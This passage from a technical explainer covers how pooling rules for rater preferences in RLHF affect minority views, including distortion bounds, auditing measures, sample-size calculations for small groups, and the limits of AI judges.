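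The exponential result depends on an unusual case with three answers, illustrated here for k = 10. One user in 2,000 has a utility of 1 for answer y and 0 for the other two. The rest have utilities of 0.1 for x, 0 for y and 1 for z. Raters nearly always compare x or y with z, and both nearly always lose. But y wins slightly more often because a few users strongly prefer it, so the reward model scores it above x. The reference policy almost never writes z, and the trained policy has to stay close to it in that respect, so training can only shift the policy between x and y. It shifts the policy toward y, whose average utility is 0.0005, rather than x, whose average utility is 0.1. This makes the policy about 200 times worse than it could have been, with the loss falling on the majority.

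Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, replied in 2026 that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and the answers that the reference policy writes. In the example, z fills the comparisons but is almost absent from the reference policy. They studied reward-based training that limits extreme scores. In a representative case, they found a distortion of order

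k × B

ignoring logarithmic factors, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the two sources. If the reference policy writes an answer 1,000 times as often as it appears in the comparisons, B must be at least 6.9. When the two sources match, the distortion is only of order k, the best possible apart from a constant factor.

The two results are compatible because the 2025 paper explicitly left the matching case open. The summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that disagreement between users does not usually make RLHF break down. A developer can reduce the mismatch by having raters compare answers from the model about to be trained. Reusing comparisons of other models' answers could increase it.

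Neither result protects minorities, because average utility can rise while a group does badly. If all ten care-home raters gave C a 3 instead of a 4, A would have the higher average, 3.4, although four people rate it 1. Nash learning can also serve only the majority. In the original example, A beats each of the other answers by six votes to four, so without a penalty Nash learning always chooses A. It varies its answers only when no answer beats all the others, as when majority preferences form a cycle. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies which people or groups cause the loss, not just the average.

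Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. They train one policy that varies its answers according to the groups a user belongs to. Given enough data, this policy comes within the same factor of the best fixed policy for each group. The error depends on the number of sampled users in the group, so to reach the same error, a group with 1% of users needs a total sample forty times as large as a group with 40% does.

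Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the group that fared worst was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The method requires the developer to know group membership both in training and when the user asks a question. It offers no better worst-case guarantee if membership is unrelated to preferences, and it doesn't help a minority that is missing from the list of groups.

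### Training towards a chosen mix of views

A developer can also set the mix of answers directly. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, used supervised training, with no reward model, to match a small Llama model's probability for each option in American opinion surveys to the share of people who chose it. On new questions, the average distance between the model's distribution and the public's was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the dataset. Adjusting only how evenly the original model spread its probabilities, with one setting for all questions, reduced the distance to 0.17, so much of the mismatch came from overconfidence.

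The method worked less well on open-ended questions from a game show where contestants guess what 100 people said. On new questions, the distance fell by only 0.07, to 0.67 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. The trained model also lost some of its creative ability.

Dierking and colleagues combine a target mix with ordinary reward training. They add a second penalty, with weight λ, for departing from the target, and prove that the best policy then has

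share of a view ∝ (share under ordinary training)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

where α = λ / (λ + β). The penalty changes how often each view appears but leaves the mix of answers within a view as it was. With β = 0.1, ordinary training gives the care-home minority's answer 1.7% of the time. A target of 60–40 raises this to 10% if λ is 0.1 and to 32% if λ is 0.9. With λ = 0.9, the minority's answer would still appear about 30% of the time if β fell towards zero.

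In the practical version of the method, one language model identifies the prompts on which a value is at stake, and another rates the position each answer takes. The target applies to all those prompts together, so the policy doesn't have to vary its answer when someone repeats a question. In two preliminary tests, the method moved the policy's answers closer to the target on one cultural value while a reward pushed them towards one side of a different value. The tests did not cover the harder case, in which the reward favours the majority's side of the same value the target is meant to balance.

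## Checking what happened to minority views

Overall accuracy can hide how a pooling rule affected minority views. In the care-home example, a reward model trained on majority labels ranks the frank verdict (A) first, the answer that gives both sides (C) second, and the answer that declines to judge (B) last. A model trained on all thirty labels ranks C first, then A, then B. Suppose the ten raters later judge three similar answers to a new prompt, their preferences haven't changed, and each model keeps its ranking.

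| Labels the model agrees with | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| All thirty | 73% | 67% |
| Those of the six | 100% | 67% |
| Those of the four | 33% | 67% |

A developer who saw only the first row would choose majority vote.

### Deciding which minority to check

The developer must first define the minority, which could be a demographic group, a cluster of raters who vote alike, or whoever dissents on a particular item. Suppose the ten raters are five women and five men, and two of the four dissenters are women. The model trained on majority labels then agrees with 73% of the labels from each gender. An audit by gender would not show the gap of 67 percentage points between the four dissenters and the other six raters.

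Real demographic groups are often mixed in this way. Ali and colleagues found that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, but neither women nor men agreed much among themselves. The difference between the two averages is therefore a poor guide to what any one woman or man thinks.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model to predict individual raters' labels on five tasks, such as judging offensiveness and politeness. Adding each rater's age, gender, race and education to the input improved the predictions. Adding an identification number for each rater improved them much more, and using both was no better than using the number alone. Neither helped with raters the model had not seen in training. The demographic details had mainly helped with raters whose combination of traits was unique, which let the model recognise the person.

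Demographics do sometimes predict how raters will judge an answer. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that they predict ratings poorly, except in a set of opinion surveys where political affiliation was highly predictive. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links polarised labels for toxicity and hate speech to raters' ethnic background. In one dataset, the few transgender raters were the most polarised. The study excluded some groups because no polarised item had more than one rater from them. Demographic checks are still worth making, especially when an answer concerns a particular demographic group, but they can miss minority views held by people across all groups.

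A cluster of raters who label items alike is the closest approximation to a minority view that people hold. Finding one requires rater identifiers and many items judged by the same people. The developer should use one part of the labels to form the clusters and another to test the reward model. If both steps use the same labels, selecting the raters who disagreed most with the majority will make the reward model seem to match them less well than the majority, even if everyone answered at random.

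Raters who dissent on a single item are easy to find, but accuracy is a useless measure for them, because a reward model that always predicts the majority's choice disagrees with all of them by definition. For this kind of minority, the developer should compare predicted and actual vote shares.

### Four measures

| Measure | Failure it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on each rater's own held-out labels | The model ranks answers against certain people's wishes | Overconfidence, and anything that happens in policy training |
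| Worst-group accuracy | A good average hides one badly served group | Groups that nobody listed |
| Gap between predicted and actual vote shares | The model treats a contested pair as settled | Which raters hold which view |
| Minority raters' judgments of the policy's answers | The finished system serves them badly | The stage of training that caused the harm |

**Accuracy on a rater's own labels** is the share of that person's held-out labels (those not used in training) for which the reward model scores the rater's choice higher. It can't reach 100% if the rater is inconsistent. If raters repeat their own choices only 68% of the time, as in the small study described earlier, even a model that always picks the answer they usually prefer could match at most 80% of their labels. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites a study in which raters were inconsistent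 about 25% of the time, which limits accuracy to about 85%. The developer should therefore report how often each group repeats its choices alongside the model's accuracy for that group.

**Worst-group accuracy** is the lowest average accuracy of any group. Two other measures are the average over all labels, in which large groups dominate, and the average over groups, which counts each group equally. *MixDPO* (2026) measured how strongly a small model trained with DPO favoured the answers chosen by raters with different levels of education. Education groups with few raters tended to score below both averages.

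**The vote-share gap** is the average, over a set of pairs, of

|predicted share preferring A − actual share preferring A|

On the two care-home pairs that divide the raters, the model trained on every label is off by 18 points. A model trained on majority labels can predict close to 100%, which would put it off by 40 points. Pairwise calibration trains models to reduce a similar gap. The measure should cover contested pairs separately, since a model can do well overall by getting the easy pairs right.

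A small gap can still hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages correctly predicts the overall 50–50 split but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. In another of their examples, people choose among three answers in the proportions 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. Only 10% of the probability is misplaced, but the model gives the least popular answer no probability at all.

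**Minority raters' judgments of the finished policy** are the only measure here that covers policy training, which can turn a 60–40 split among raters into one answer appearing 98% of the time. The developer shows minority raters unlabeled answers from the finished policy and from a policy trained under another pooling rule. The raters say which answer is better and whether each is acceptable.

The question about acceptability matters because both policies may leave out what the minority wants. For the five-country survey in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang and colleagues found that answers sampled from several models were still too alike to reveal people's differing values. Measures based on raters' choices can't detect a missing option, because raters can choose only among the answers they see, but asking raters to write down what they would have wanted can reveal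 one.

### How many labels a small group needs

Suppose the developer has fifty held-out labels from a minority, and the reward model agrees with 60% of them. The usual 95% interval is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.60 ± 0.136

or roughly 46% to 74%. If the model agrees with 70% of the majority's labels, the developer cannot tell whether it serves the minority worse or the fifty labels were unlucky.

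*KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing models that predict patients' medical risks, gives a formula for the smallest gap that an audit can reliably detect. Applied to accuracy, with n labels from each group, it is

smallest detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the average accuracy. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. With p at 65%, detecting a ten-point gap takes about 357 labels from each group, and detecting a five-point gap takes about 1,430. With only fifty labels from each group, the smallest detectable gap is 27 points, and the audit would notice a real ten-point gap less than one time in five.

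Extra labels from the majority help only a little. If the majority supplies nine times as many labels as the minority, the minority still needs about 200. Many audits fall short of such numbers. In *KAISEN*'s benchmark, the median group had 308 patients and the smallest had 30.

These calculations assume that every label is independent, which is false if each rater labels many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real labels to find how many are needed to tell a good model from a slightly worse one. In a toxicity dataset, the same raters had judged all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation included this batching, the number of labels needed to compare the models' accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

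Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required number of labels by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of labels per rater and ρ is the correlation between results for the same rater. If ρ is 0.1, a ten-point gap requires approximately these numbers from each group:

| Labels per rater | Labels needed | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 357 | 357 |
| 10 | 678 | 68 |
| 50 | 2,106 | 42 |

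If the four care-home dissenters labeled 100 pairs each, their 400 labels would be worth only about 37 independent ones as evidence about other people who share their view. This correction for repeated raters doesn't apply if the developer only wants to know how the model treats those four.

Comparing two pooling rules on the same minority labels takes fewer labels than comparing the minority with the majority, because labels that both reward models get right or both get wrong cancel out. If the models differ on 20% of the labels and one is ten percentage points more accurate, about 150 labels are enough, before any correction for raters who gave more than one. This comparison also addresses the developer's choice of pooling rule more directly than one between the minority and the majority, who may differ in how consistent they are.

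Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a group's results must be, given its size, to count as evidence of unequal treatment. A model that is right 70% of the time will get two labels in a row wrong 9% of the time by chance, so if a minority supplied only two labels, getting both wrong would not show harm at the usual 5% threshold.

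*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. A ten-point gap with an interval of 3 to 17 points counts as 3, and one with an interval of −5 to 25 counts as zero. This prevents a developer from retraining a model to fix a gap that is only noise. But a group can get a zero because the developer recruited few of its members. The audit should report such a group as unresolved and publish the number of labels, the interval and the smallest detectable gap.

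### Why AI judges cannot stand in for the minority

Collecting this many human labels is expensive, so developers often have a language model judge the answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested such a judge using the instructions from the Arena-Hard benchmark. The table shows how often it picked a winner rather than declaring a tie.

| Human raters' labels | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
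|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Strongly preferred opposite answers | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge picked a winner about as often when raters strongly disagreed about a pair as when they agreed, so its verdicts don't show where people disagree.

On contested pairs where one answer complied with a request and the other refused, it preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Among refusals in these pairs, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while those that simply said they couldn't help lost 71%. When a request was vague, answers that covered several readings scored an average of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for answers that asked what the user meant.

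Zhang and colleagues also checked the verdicts on the divisive WildBench prompts described earlier. In the 21 cases where one answer complied and the other did not, WildBench's AI judge preferred the compliant answer every time. In six other cases a model asked for clarification, and the judge preferred the other answer in five. These are small numbers, and complying may have been right for some of the prompts. But a policy trained to refuse whenever any rater objected would score lower on such a benchmark for refusing as intended.

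They recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would make the scores fairer to such policies but leave contested questions untested, so the developer would need to test those separately with human raters.

A judge might do better if the developer asked it to predict how people would split. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 8 to 671 billion parameters. Some were reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. On items where at least a third of raters dissented, the reasoning models predicted the split better than ordinary chat models in only 18% of comparisons. In a small sample, their written reasoning tended to rest on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way.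 Prompting the ordinary models to reason step by step did improve their predictions.

On the contested HelpSteer2 pairs, the best result was an average error of 18 points. That is worse than always answering "50%", which could never be off by more than 17 points because the selection left only pairs with a vote share between 33% and 67%. On a random sample of HelpSteer2 pairs, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was at most 0.23. Small models trained on human votes had an error of only 9 to 11 points on the contested pairs, but their correlation on the random sample was close to zero. They had probably learned what a typical split looks like without learning which pairs cause one.

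The reasoning models in that study were from the DeepSeek-R1 series of early 2025, and newer models may predict splits better. A developer can check this by testing a judge on pairs that a large human panel has already voted on.

A model used as a judge may also agree with some groups more than others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that language models' labels resemble those of some demographic groups more than others, and that on one dataset the pattern changed from model to model. Replacing the judge could therefore change which minority appears well served. Prompting a model to reflect a group's views is not a reliable remedy. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) used prompts to steer reward models towards particular groups, but the models still matched several groups' opinions poorly.

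### What to record and publish

Outsiders can check an audit only if the developer publishes enough to repeat it. Wu and Bodhwani suggest a minimum list for publication, which includes whose judgments define success, how the developer collected them, and the size and uncertainty of every subgroup result. Pooling requires a few more entries, shown here for a developer who used majority vote in the care-home example.

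| Record | Care-home entry |
|---|---|
| Panel composition | Ten raters, with their countries, languages, how the developer recruited them and how many labels each gave |
| Minority checked | Four raters who dissented together on earlier prompts |
| Pooling rule | Majority vote, including what happens to ties |
| Dropped items | None; keeping only unanimous pairs would have removed 20 of the 30 labels |
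| Weights by group | 60% for the six and 40% for the four, before and after any weighting |
| Result under another rule | Agreement with the four is 33% under majority vote and 67% when training on every label |

The developer should report weights and dropped items separately for each group. A filter that removes 10% of all labels may remove most of the labels from a minority. Outsiders will also find it hard to trust safeguards such as a minimum weight unless they can see the resulting weights.

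Individual labels are more useful than any summary because other people can pool them again using their own rules. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for keeping them in preference datasets, partly because they make it possible to train distributional reward models. But privacy limits what a developer can release. If a model can identify a rater from their age, gender, race and education, a reader may be able to as well. One compromise is to publish labels under random identifiers with only broad demographic categories, and give outside auditors the full records under a confidentiality agreement.

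If training a second policy under another pooling rule costs too much, the developer can train only a second reward model under that rule, using the same labels, which is far cheaper. The developer can then publish the pairs on which the two reward models choose different winners, with each group's votes, and have minority raters judge the policy's answers to those prompts first. Ali and colleagues call for periodic audits because people's judgments of safety change over time, and each audit could reuse these contested prompts.
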